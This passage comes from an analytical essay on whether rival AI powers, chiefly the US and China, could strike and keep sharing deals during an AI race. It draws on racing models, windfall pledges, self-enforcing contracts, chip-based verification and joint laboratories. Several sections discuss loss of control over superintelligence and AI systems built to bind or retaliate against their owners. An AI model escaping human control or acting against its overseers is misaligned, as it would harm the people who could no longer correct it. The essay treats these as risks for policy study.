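AI companies have private information of this kind whenever they use a model internally before releasing it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competing firms that can observe one another's internal capabilities only after a delay. Comparing released models therefore shows where the race stood some time ago. If two laboratories each hold their models back for six months, they can look level in public even after one has begun to improve much faster. The same delay can hide more progress when AI is improving faster.

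A laboratory could prove its lead by demonstrating its model, but it might lose part of that lead by doing so. The rival could train its own model on the outputs (distillation) or learn that some approach works. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists similar dangers even for joint work on safety, which could expose sensitive technology or advance a rival's capabilities more than one's own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will promote secrecy. If so, rivals will find it harder to verify each other's strength as competition intensifies.

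Secrecy can also make both sides overconfident. If two identical laboratories each compare their best internal model with the best model the other has released, each will conclude that it is ahead. A careful laboratory would allow for what its rival is holding back, but it would have to guess how much that is.

### When both sides expect to win

Suppose each side puts its own chance of winning at q. With logarithmic utility, each demands at least 10^(4q) units. A fixed division can satisfy both only if their demands total no more than 10,000. Because the demands are equal, each can be at most 5,000, which limits q to about 92.5%, the same as for an even split. Above that limit, each side wants more than half of the total. The surpluses below are illustrations from the same formulas.

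| Chance of winning that each side gives itself | Surplus with logarithmic utility (units) | Surplus with square-root utility (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | about 4,900 |
| 70% | 8,738 | about 120 |
| 80% | 6,830 | no fixed division works |
| 90% | 2,038 | no fixed division works |
| 95% | no fixed division works | no fixed division works |

Two sides that strongly fear losing can therefore disagree a lot about their chances and still reach a deal. With logarithmic utility, two sides that each put their chance of winning at 80% still have most of the prize to bargain over. With square-root utility, no deal is acceptable to both if each puts its chance above about 70%, which two proud governments could easily do.

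The limit applies only to deals that fix each side's share in advance. The rivals could instead let the race decide who gets the larger share and have the winner pay the loser. If the winner hands over 1,000 units, a side that gives itself a 95% chance of winning values the deal at about 8,060 units, compared with 6,310 for racing without it. Both sides can prefer the deal at once, because each expects to win and pay but wants protection in case it is wrong. The winner's promise that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe could take this form. But with the square root, two sides this confident would agree only to a payment below about 90 units, under 1% of the prize.

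Confident rivals may also want the contest to go ahead. In Hirshleifer's horse-racing example, a race costs $100 to run, but knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner who expects to make $90 by betting on their own horse can't profitably pay for the race alone, but several equally confident owners will share the cost. Likewise, two governments that are both sure of winning may spend heavily on a race that an impartial observer would think not worth running.

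### Whether ambiguity is itself the danger

In the insurance argument, uncertainty is useful and rivals should exploit it while it lasts, but the political scientist Sarah Kreps regards it as the main threat. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI, when states can't tell what their rivals have or would refuse to tolerate. A state that can't distinguish defensive preparations from offensive ones assumes the worst and arms itself, which alarms its rival. The state may even strike before the rival gets stronger.

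Kreps's historical example is 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow were deeply uncertain about each other while crises broke out over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles, because much of the progress is in code, data and private computing clusters. Kreps recommends that states move quickly while letting others see roughly how far they have got, for instance through compute tracking, hardware audits and energy monitoring. She concedes that this is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that opens up may be at a disadvantage if its rival stays secretive.

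Kreps's argument and the insurance argument are partly about different unknowns. Insurance depends on not knowing who will win, whereas Kreps worries about not knowing what a rival has and intends. If the United States and China are close in the race, inspections could reassure both and still leave the outcome open.

The two aims conflict when openness would reveal a clear leader. Suppose both governments put each side's odds of winning at 50%, and an inspection will raise one side's odds to 90%. If they inspect before signing, the surplus falls from 9,800 units to 6,016. But if each government starts out 95% sure it will win, no fixed division is possible, and the same inspection creates a surplus of 6,016 units. Hatchondo finds both effects in a market where investors hold different beliefs. Better information reduces the disagreement that discourages investors from sharing risk, but it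 also removes some of the risk they could have shared, so welfare can rise or fall.

Kreps is therefore right about rivals who disagree badly, and the insurance argument is right about rivals who agree that the race is open. Rivals who agree should settle the division before they inspect, so that what they learn can't spoil the bargain. The effect of information that reaches only one side, for example through spying, is harder to judge. In the model of *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026), improving one party's information at first makes peace more likely if the two start equally well informed. If they start unequal, a further improvement can make peace less likely.

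Kreps's preference for speed is the weaker part of her case. Faster progress shortens the ambiguous period but also leaves less time to negotiate. She assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would make the ambiguous period long and tense. In the same collection, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, and he warned that speed leads competitors to cut corners on safety. If his prediction is closer to the truth, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, and rushing would gain little.

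### Who has to know about a lead

A lead may be unnoticed by anyone, known only to the side that holds it, or acknowledged by both sides. Suppose the United States really has a 95% chance of winning, and a side that doesn't know this puts the odds at 50%.

| Who knows about the American lead | Least the US will accept (units, logarithm) | Least China will accept (units, logarithm) | Surplus with logarithm (units) | Surplus with square root (units) |
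|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | about 4,900 |
| Only the United States | 6,310 | 100 | 3,590 | no fixed division works |
| Both countries | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | about 930 |

The lead doesn't affect the bargaining until someone notices it. Almost all of the damage comes when the United States finds out, because it then needs little insurance. If China then finds out too, the surplus recovers slightly, and with the square root a deal becomes possible again, although the United States would want at least 90% of everything.

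A leader in this position would like its rival to know the truth, but may be unable to prove its lead without giving part of it away. China could reasonably dismiss a demand for 63% as a bluff, since an American government with even odds would gain by making the same demand. A close public ranking of released models doesn't show that generous terms are still available either, because the leader may have lost interest in such terms after seeing its own unreleased models.

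## Shared danger as a reason for a known leader to agree

A leader may want a deal even when everyone knows it is ahead, if racing could destroy the prize, for instance by producing an AI that nobody can control. A deal that makes the race safer then gives the two sides more to divide. The insurance argument leaves this out because it treats the prize as fixed, so a side that is sure of winning has no reason to insure against losing. Shared danger is the most serious theoretical challenge to the claim that time for an agreement runs out once a leader emerges.

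### How a race makes the winner careless

Most formal work on this danger starts from the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

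How hard the teams race depends on their enmity, e, which measures how bad a rival's win is compared with disaster. If a disaster is worth 0 to a team and its own safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e. A team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's win is as bad as a disaster, while a team with an e of 0 doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore accepts defeat if s is at most Δ/e. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is at least e.

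With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4. The leader is certain to win the race but still has a 60% chance of ending up with nothing. Insurance against losing is worthless to it, but it would give up a lot to reduce the competitive pressure from the laggard.

### Giving up part of the prize to win safely

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, calculate how much a leader would gain by agreeing. They add to their model of the race a version of the Windfall Clause, under which the winner gives a fixed share of its prize to good causes. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs. Because it reduces the winner's prize, it narrows the gap between winning and losing, so the laggard has less reason to cut corners and the leader can be more careful.

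How much the leader gives up depends on how the teams value the donations. Suppose they judge a donated prize to be 40% as bad as disaster, so that it is worth 0.6 to them, and keep e at 0.5. If the leader is 0.2 ahead, its best pledge is about 71% of the prize. Winning safely is then worth 0.71, and losing to a safe winner is worth 0.57. The laggard could still win by running a 20% risk of disaster, but an 80% chance of 0.71 is also worth 0.57, so the laggard gains nothing by taking the risk. The leader can take full precautions and still win, and its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.71.

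The figures below apply the formulas of Bova and colleagues to other leads.

| Leader's lead | Leader's payoff without a pledge | Best pledge (share of the prize) | Leader's payoff with it | Laggard's payoff without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 87% | 0.65 | 0.10 and 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 71% | 0.71 | 0.20 and 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 53% | 0.79 | 0.30 and 0.55 |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 16% | 0.94 | 0.45 and 0.52 |
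| 0.5 or more | 1.00 | none | 1.00 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

In every row, both teams know the size of the lead and who will win, so the leader can have a reason to agree even when its lead is public. It loses that reason once its lead is secure. With a lead of 0.45, it gains only about 0.04 from the best pledge. From 0.5 upwards, it can take every precaution without being overtaken, so any pledge would leave it worse off.

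Paying the rival directly would work better than paying charities, because the laggard gains more from money of its own. For example, if the lead is still 0.2 and the leader values what its rival holds at half its worth, in line with e = 0.5, giving the laggard a third of the prize is enough to make full safety possible. The leader's payoff is then 0.83 and the laggard's is 0.67, both higher than with donations. This arrangement is much closer to the bargain between Washington and Beijing than the original pledge is, but it too is worth nothing to a leader that is 0.5 ahead.

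The more the teams hate to see each other win, the larger a lead has to be before it is secure, so hostility gives a leader reason to keep bargaining over a pledge for longer. Dislike of the donations gives it reason to stop sooner. If the teams thought a donated prize was 60% as bad as disaster, the leader would refuse any pledge once its lead passed about 0.33.

### When a late pledge is easier

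Bova and colleagues also find that pledges are often easier to agree on after firms know their capabilities than before. An early pledge has to guarantee safety however close the race turns out to be, which in their model means giving away everything. With two firms, e = 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, each firm expects a payoff of about 0.58 without a pledge. Giving everything to causes that are 40% as bad as disaster raises that only to 0.60. A late pledge can be just large enough for the actual lead.

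The comparison that seems to reverse the timing argument makes late pledges look better than they are. In the same case, the lead is 0.5 or more about 56% of the time, and a leader that far ahead has no reason to pledge anything. Bova and colleagues still include these races in their average when they measure how much dislike of the donations a late pledge can withstand. Late agreement is easier when the race turns out to be close, but otherwise shared danger gives the leader no reason to agree.

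The model's other strong assumption is that safety depends very sharply on the prize. In the model, a pledge and the capability the leader already has are enough to cut the risk of disaster from 60% to zero. If nobody knew how to make the AI safe, even by developing it slowly, the leader would get much less in return for giving up its prize.

### What a public lead does to the danger

The leader would sign because the race is dangerous, so it matters whether learning who is ahead raises or lowers that danger. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that risk can rise as teams learn more about each other. When enmity between teams (e) is high, a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts more from safety than it would if it didn't know.

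Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that learning each other's capabilities can affect states in two opposite ways. States compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut corners on safety to win if they discover they are close. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small advantage in performance improves the odds of winning. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the slightest advantage wins outright, so two close rivals have a strong incentive to sacrifice safety for it. If luck plays a larger part, cutting corners improves a state's odds less, and open knowledge of each side's capabilities can make the race safer.

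Discovering a wide gap therefore weakens both of the leader's motives for a deal. The leader is less likely to lose, so it has less need to insure against losing, and the race is less dangerous, so it has less reason to make concessions to reduce the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of when states deploy technologies before making them safe, similarly finds that a laggard with little capability doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A leader facing such a rival can slow down without the rival's agreement. Discovering that the rivals are level strengthens both motives for a deal.

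### Danger that both sides would suffer anyway

A harder objection is that shared danger may not restrain anyone, however large it is. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two countries that are both about to deploy advanced AI. The AI works safely with probability π and is worth V to the country that deploys it first. Deploying costs I, and a failure causes each country a loss of D, whichever of them caused it. A country that goes first expects πV, minus I, minus its expected loss from a disaster. If it lets its rival go first, it gains nothing but has the same expected loss from a disaster.

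Because the expected loss is the same in both cases, it drops out of the comparison. Each country deploys if πV is larger than I, whether D is a recession or extinction. Suppose the AI has an even chance of being safe, deployment costs 1 and a disaster would cause a loss of 100. A country would deploy for any prize above 2, although the gamble is worth taking only for a prize above 102.

Tan argues that sharing the prize can restore restraint. If the loser is guaranteed a share S, a country has reason to go first only when (1 − 2S)πV is larger than I, so with equal shares there is no reason to hurry. But the share has to be large. In the example just given, promising the loser 40% raises the prize that triggers deployment only from 2 to 10. The share would have to reach about 49.5% before neither country deployed too soon, and leaders are the least likely to offer that much.

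A leader that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium. It equals D multiplied by the difference between the two sides' probabilities of safety, so it grows with the severity of the possible disaster.

D cancels out only if the rival will deploy an equally dangerous AI when the leader holds back. That is most plausible when the two are level. If the rival is a year behind, a leader that waits lowers the danger for that year, so D counts again. D also counts when the leader compares racing with an agreement that binds both sides, since both would be safer under the agreement. Tan's result is therefore strong evidence that a frightened leader would not stop on its own in a close race, but much weaker evidence that it would refuse a treaty. Tan similarly distinguishes the result from that of a paper by Abraham,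 Kavner and Moon, which finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. That paper considers the choice before the race begins, while Tan assumes that the rival is already accelerating.

### Whether racing endangers the racer

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. They grant the usual assumptions of people who favour a race: the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about their own survival. But a system that can overwhelm any army is also the worst system to lose control of. It would probably have to improve very fast to give one country such an advantage, which would leave little time to make it safe. The few people who controlled it could also use it to take over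 their own country.

The other danger Katzke and Futerman describe is war, which bears most directly on a known leader. A nuclear-armed rival that expects to end up at the leader's mercy may attack data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. The two think the leader could avoid this only if the rival didn't understand what superintelligence meant, didn't know how far the project had got, or thought it could still win. A visible lead rules out the second condition and makes the third unlikely. They cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. Its designers thought such a country would feel justified in attacking because no earlier treaty guaranteed its autonomy. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose, among other things, a promise to respect the loser's sovereignty. The risk of attack would give the leader a reason to make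 that promise for its own protection.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it believed the other would. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone is worth 2, a mutual race is worth 1, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. In the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, a state would do better to race regardless of what its rival did.

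This argument depends on racing alone being worth little. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek security rather than dominance, so a leader that wins gains little beyond safety from its rival. A government that wanted to run the world would value racing alone much more, and the dilemma could disappear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable.

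Katzke and Futerman describe such a case themselves. The United States thinks its superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping control. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. If a long lead cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5%, the United States would be safer waiting, even without an agreement. A state that cares only about security thus grows more willing to stop as its lead grows.

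Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also conclude in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in nobody's interest, partly because the winner may not gain a decisive strategic advantage. That means the leader has less to lose by holding back.

### A leader that wants to stop and a laggard that doesn't

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* quantifies this difference between the two sides. In its model, each country either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which makes its AI safe but slows it down. The harm from a catastrophe, C, is measured in multiples of the benefit of a safe win. The thresholds below come from the model's formulas, assuming the loser gets nothing and small leads matter a great deal (σ = 0.1).

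| Leader's odds if both choose the same policy | Value of C above which the leader joins a mutual pause | Value of C above which the laggard joins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 3.1 |
| 90% | none needed | 3.7 |
| 99% | none needed | 4.1 |

As the leader pulls further ahead, it becomes more willing to pause, while the laggard becomes less willing. The leader is likely to win anyway, so speeding up gains it little and exposes it to catastrophe. The laggard's best chance of winning is to race while the leader is being careful.

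That gives even a strong favourite a reason to share. Suppose C is 3 and the leader's odds are 90%. Without a deal, the leader pauses on its own and the laggard races, which cuts the leader's chance of winning to about 67% and its expected payoff to 0.52. If the winner promised the loser about 8% of the prize, the laggard would pause too, and the leader's expected payoff would rise to 0.84. (The original model doesn't include this promise, but the calculation uses the model's payoffs.) If C were 1.5, the winner would have to promise about 26%, and the leader would still gain. If C were above 3.7, the laggard would pause without a promise.

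The thresholds are sensitive to the assumed 15% risk. At 90% odds, the laggard joins a pause only when C is above about 6.1 if racing carries a 5% risk, or above about 1.9 if the risk is 30%. The leader also gives up little by pausing in this model, because it keeps its odds of winning and the whole prize when both countries pause. The countries choose once, know the size of the gap, and can only race or stop. A leader's support for a pause in this model is not evidence that it would give up more of the prize than needed to keep the laggard from racing.

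Cooperation requires more of the leader in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Its two firms can change speed at any time, and danger appears whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. The leader may pause while its rival catches up, after which both move forward at the pace of safety research, but only if the danger is high enough and safety research isn't too far behind. Otherwise the leader races to keep its lead.

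Even at an intermediate level of danger, the leader's choice can depend on what it expects from its rival. In one example, a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will never slow down gets 0.345 per unit of initial profit by racing, and 0.340 by waiting for the rival to catch up and then racing again. It would prefer to wait if it expected the rival to slow down afterwards. A known leader may therefore need an assurance about its rival's future speed more than a share of anything.

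### How dangerous the race has to be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much an agreement could reduce the risk of catastrophe. In its model, three identical laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins them all, but each considers only its own share of the danger that its speed adds, and arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. In the main scenario, racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the best common pace for all three, the same progress would take 69 months and the risk would be about 6%.

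Much of the difference comes from competition for the prize. If the prize made up a quarter of what was at stake instead of half, with everything else the same, the risk from racing would fall from 75% to about 49%. Restraint by one laboratory reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three slowed to the agreed pace alone, the others would slow only partly, and the risk would fall to 57%.

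Gan's model assumes that no laboratory is ahead, and he notes that a visible lead could change his results. His payoff formula can still be applied to a laboratory that is sure to win. Suppose one laboratory is sure to win the prize if all three race, and the other two offer a common rule in return for part of the prize. At a 75% risk of catastrophe, the leader would accept even if it kept only about 7% of the prize, because racing would probably leave it with nothing. The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At a 25% risk, which Gan also considers, the leader would want to keep at least 79% of the prize.

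In both cases the leader would accept the common rule if it could keep the whole prize. So a leader that fears disaster is easier to persuade to slow down than to share, and how much it would share depends on how likely it thinks disaster is. Gan's figures are scenarios rather than forecasts, and the surveys of AI researchers he cites give median estimates of only 5% to 10% for the chance of catastrophe. A government or company that accepted those estimates would bargain much harder than one that put the chance at 75%.

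## Whether an early deal holds once the winner is known

A government that signs a sharing deal in case it loses may end up winning. It then only loses by keeping the deal. In Forethought's contest for 10,000 units, a winner that honours an even split gives 5,000 units to a rival that can no longer threaten it. If both sides expect the winner to refuse, the deal protects neither of them against losing.

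### Why people share without being forced to

People often share risks even when no court can force them to. Villagers give food to neighbours whose crops have failed, and families support members who lose their income. Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, explains that people who are rich today help others because they expect to be poor again some day and will want help then. An agreement that relies only on this expectation is self-enforcing, meaning that neither party ever gains by breaking it.

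Kocherlakota gives an example in which a coin toss each period decides which of two people receives the only unit of food. Each values an amount of food at its square root and cares half as much about the next period as about the current one. To the person holding the food, sharing it evenly now and in future is worth about 1.41. Eating it all and doing without the agreement from then on is worth 1.5, so that person would break an agreement to share evenly. By the same formula, an agreement that let the lucky person keep 64% could hold, because staying and leaving would both be worth exactly 1.5. An even split would hold only if each person cared at least 59% as much about the next period as about the current one.

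Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, shows that people eventually share risk fully if they are patient enough, and never do if they are not. Real villages also seem to fall short of full sharing. In *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, Ligon, Thomas and Worrall start from the finding that villagers' consumption still moves with their own income, and suggest that the temptation to leave the arrangement may explain it.

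A decisive strategic advantage removes the winner's reason to share, because the winner does not expect to be poor again. Suppose two rivals care 95% as much about next year as about this one, and whoever is ahead stays ahead unless a coin toss reshuffles their positions. The leader will keep to an even split only if the chance of a reshuffle is at least about 7% a year. With no chance of a reshuffle, it will share nothing. (This extends Kocherlakota's example, in which a coin toss sets positions every period.) Self-enforcing deals therefore work best between rivals that keep overtaking each other, and worst when one rival wins for good.

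The protection an early deal offers can also shrink before the winner is known. Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, studied a firm and a worker who can each leave at any time and trade at a fluctuating market wage. Their best contract holds the wage steady until one of them would rather leave, then changes it just enough to prevent that. Suppose Washington and Beijing agree on an even split when each is equally likely to win, and adjust it in the same way. Once the American chance of winning reaches 95%, the United States will stay only if it gets at least 6,310 units, which leaves China 3,690. At 99%, China gets 880, and after an American victory it gets almost nothing. These adjustments keep the leader in the deal, but they reduce the laggard's protection against losing as losing becomes more likely.

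### What it would take to hold a winner

*Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market* (Thomas and Worrall, 2007) adds a cost of quitting, so a party stays if staying is worth at least as much as leaving minus that cost. Even a permanent winner can therefore be held to a deal if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the share it owes. In Forethought's contest, the penalty would have to be at least 5,000 units for an even split, or 2,000 if the winner owes a fifth.

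Nothing the parties own today is that valuable. In Moorhouse's example, each country starts with 10 units, so even if the United States placed everything it had in escrow (held by a third party and forfeited if the United States broke the deal), it would be risking 10 units to keep 5,000. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this the power shift problem. A penalty that looks heavy now may be trivial to a state that AI has made vastly richer. Intentions can also change, since new leaders take office and the prospect of dominance may alter what current leaders want.

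Patell and Guest also explain why gestures of goodwill prove little, even when they require real sacrifice. A government that plans to betray its rivals has even more reason than an honest one to keep them calm until it has won, so it will make the same sacrifices. The risk to its reputation may not deter it from betrayal either. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments would have little power left to punish the betrayal.

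Patell and Guest have in mind a more modest promise than sharing half of everything. The United States would promise not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival, and a winner would give up much less by keeping that promise. They think even this promise is hard to make believable if everyone is certain that the United States will dominate. Making it believable is easier if rivals doubt that dominance is possible or expect it to be temporary, because they then need to believe the promise only enough to decide that an attack isn't worth the risk.

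A sharing deal doesn't need complete trust. With even odds of winning, a government that intends to keep its own word should sign an even split if it sees more than about an 8% chance that its rival would keep its word too, assuming logarithmic utility, or about 42% with square-root utility. The threshold is higher for a leader. Even with logarithmic utility, it is about 33% for a side with 80% odds of winning and 73% for one with 90% odds. So as a side's lead grows, a promise from its rival that was credible enough for it to sign at the start stops being enough.

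### Keeping the rivals level

The most direct remedy is to prevent either side from winning. Moorhouse suggests that the two powers could agree to grow at rates that roughly preserve their starting balance, and to answer small breaches with small retaliation. Each would then still need the other's cooperation, as Kocherlakota's villagers do. For this to work, each side must be able to see the other's resources and capabilities, both must care enough about the future, and no single breach can give either side a decisive advantage.

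That last condition may require the two sides to stay vulnerable to each other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences so that each country could still be hit by the other's missiles. AI powers might similarly each keep a way to disable the other's systems.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think governments could cap the computing power in data centres by tracking chips from the factory onwards. But better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and AI systems that do research can find such algorithms faster, so one country could still pull away under the cap. Limiting what models can do would address that directly, but it needs tests that a cheating country can't fool. Moorhouse similarly worries that a country might secretly build up whatever it needs to break away.

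Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to argue that such agreements could last. They consider a country that values winning about one and a half times as much as keeping the existing balance, and that would have at most a 75% chance of winning if it broke the agreement first. They calculate that a perceived 10% risk of catastrophe in the renewed race could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement. This result depends heavily on how much a country values winning. A government that valued it at five times the existing balance would have to perceive a much higher risk of catastrophe to stay in.

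The leader also has to give up its lead. Aarne and Petrie expect leaders to offer something narrower, such as a guarantee not to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. They think laggards would be wise to want more, because a laggard that settled for the narrow guarantee will be too weak to renegotiate by the time somebody invents an unforeseen weapon.

### Building the inspector into the chip

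To address the problem of what rivals can see, Aarne and Petrie propose that each AI chip carry a security processor inside a tamper-resistant casing. The processor could block forbidden work, or prove to outsiders what kind of work the chip had done, while keeping the rest private.

No government would rely on a processor that its rival had designed alone. One answer is to give every chip two processors, made by opposing blocs, and have the chip lock down if their results differ. Inspectors would also take apart a sample of finished chips. If they examined one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of a batch of 1,000 doctored chips. They would still have to keep track of older chips that lack the paired processors, since a country could collect those in a secret data centre.

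Aarne and Petrie conclude that a deal would probably be more stable if the chips only reported on compliance than if they enforced common rules that no country could change without the others' signatures. Under enforcement, a country that wanted out would have to manufacture new chips, which would give its rivals time to react. But if one country secretly found a flaw that freed its own chips, its rival would still be locked into the rules. With reporting alone, both sides could drop the rules as soon as either detected a breach.

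Protected chips could also let a leader share its models as it develops them, by copying each new one onto its rival's chips. The rival could run the models in private but couldn't take them apart, and the leader couldn't withdraw them. The rival's access would then no longer depend on the winner's goodwill, which makes this the most promising use of the technology for a sharing deal. But the leader could still hold back its best model, and Aarne and Petrie think automatic sharing would be hard to enforce without a trusted go-between. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the chips may take several years to develop.

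### Settling the terms in stages

The two sides could also agree on less at a time. Moorhouse imagines a first deal covering only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years and committing them to negotiate the rest towards the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know what the continent's resources would be worth to them. *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, which tests its predictions on a random sample of international agreements, finds that states are more likely to limit an agreement's duration when they face more uncertainty and are more averse to risk.

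Each side can see whether the other keeps to the current terms and attends the review talks, but it may not see what the other is preparing for them. Both sides know from the start that whoever is ahead at the review date will dictate the new terms, so they may race to get ahead as the date approaches and break the original deal before it expires. Staging works best when neither side is likely to win before the review, but in that case the side that is behind has less to fear even without staging.

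### AI that binds its owner

A government could give the power to retaliate to an AI system that will use it even when retaliation no longer serves any purpose. Moorhouse compares this to Dead Hand, a Soviet mechanism for answering a nuclear attack automatically, except that the AI system's response would be proportional to the breach. A government could also give an AI system the means to damage the government's own country if its leaders broke the deal. That would supply the missing penalty, because the winner would have more to lose as it grew richer.

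A rival would have to believe that the system works this way, and Patell and Guest give several reasons to doubt that it could. Developers cannot yet reliably make models refuse requests, and anyone who has a model's trained parameters can cheaply train its refusals away. The rival would need proof that every known system is bound and that no unknown system exists. A bound AI might still help invent a technology that its owner could later use against the rival without any AI.

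It would also have to refuse to build a successor that lacked the same restraint, and so would every successor after it. If this worked, its owner could no longer correct a mistake in the original instructions, and people with bad aims could use the same method to make their own principles permanent.

The two powers might instead jointly build a military force strong enough to deter either of them and controlled by AI systems bound to uphold the deal. No such world police has ever been feasible, because capturing it would bring more power than anything else in politics. Moorhouse hopes that jointly designed AI could be tamper-proof and easy for both to verify. Both governments could certainly watch it being built. But the force would have to stay stronger than anything the leading country could build on its own, and if the shared design were flawed, neither country could overpower it. The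 force would also have to exist before the race is won, so the leader could escape it by letting the project run late.

### One laboratory, or one AI

Rivals could also merge some of their institutions, which would make them harder to separate. European countries gradually merged their trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies, partly to make war between them unthinkable. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose the equivalent for AI, which is to merge a top American laboratory with a top Chinese one and channel both governments' AI investment into the combined lab.

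The proposal relies on the fact that a trained model can be copied at almost no cost, so a leader can bring its rival level overnight by sharing. A plain promise to share wouldn't work, because either country could keep its best model secret and hand over a worse one. If the two countries' joint laboratory is the best in the world, both know they are at the frontier. Each country would get its own version of the model, adapted to its politics and values. They would also divide the computing power for running models roughly equally, since a country with 10,000 times less of it could run 10,000 times fewer copies.

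Each government could see the joint laboratory's staff, budget and results, but could not easily detect a second laboratory that used everything the joint one learned and added a secret improvement. If the joint laboratory pays the highest salaries and buys the most chips, a secret rival is harder to run but still possible. Aarne and Petrie note that the chips they describe could help to check that no frontier development happens elsewhere. Dividing computing power has a further weakness, because a country that hosts the data centres could seize them. A country that is clearly ahead would also give up most of its lead on the day it joined.

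In the comments on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, one reader suggests that the two countries build a single "consensus" superintelligence. Each country could have some fixed influence over it, or they could agree on a few moral principles or a process of moral reflection and train it on both Western and Chinese texts. Each side presumably thinks that honest reflection would prove it right, so both might expect to do well. A shared superintelligence would also solve the enforcement problem, because there would be no separate winner to break the deal.

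The commenter admits that this is far from anything politicians would now consider. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, replies that if the two countries could cooperate that closely, they should agree not to build superintelligence until people broadly agree on how to do so safely. Dickens seems right that such an agreement should come first, but this doesn't seem to be a good objection to sharing, because a pause postpones the question of who gets what until a time when the two countries' odds of winning may be less even.

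Moorhouse is unsure whether any mix of these remedies would make a great power keep such a deal, but is more hopeful than not. That seems optimistic for a deal that promises an even split, because each remedy has to be working before one side can do without the deal, and several depend on technology that nobody has built.

### What contract law can do

Lawyers have long dealt with promises that outlive the conditions they were made under. *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, O'Keefe's report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies that experience to agreements signed before advanced AI arrives. His main advice is to leave some decisions until people know more, but to bind the parties now to accept those decisions within agreed limits.

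The simplest way to do this is with an option, which holds an offer open until its recipient chooses to accept. Parties can also write a standard, such as a duty to use "best efforts", instead of a precise rule, or agree to renegotiate if certain events occur. They can send disputes to an expert, a standing panel or an arbitrator.

Courts can enforce a promise to meet a general standard only if something shows what the standard requires. An American court enforced a promise to market books with due professional skill, because publishing had recognised practices. Another court refused to enforce a promise to use best efforts to agree on a new contract, because nothing showed what those efforts should be. A treaty promising each country a "fair share" of superintelligence would be hard to enforce for the same reason.

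The law also excuses people from an agreement when events destroy its basis. Treaty law has a version of this rule, but it covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and O'Keefe cites a legal scholar who found no case in which a state had successfully relied on it in court. A winner could hardly claim that victory was unforeseen when the treaty was about who would win. The loser would therefore have the better legal argument, but nobody would enforce the treaty.

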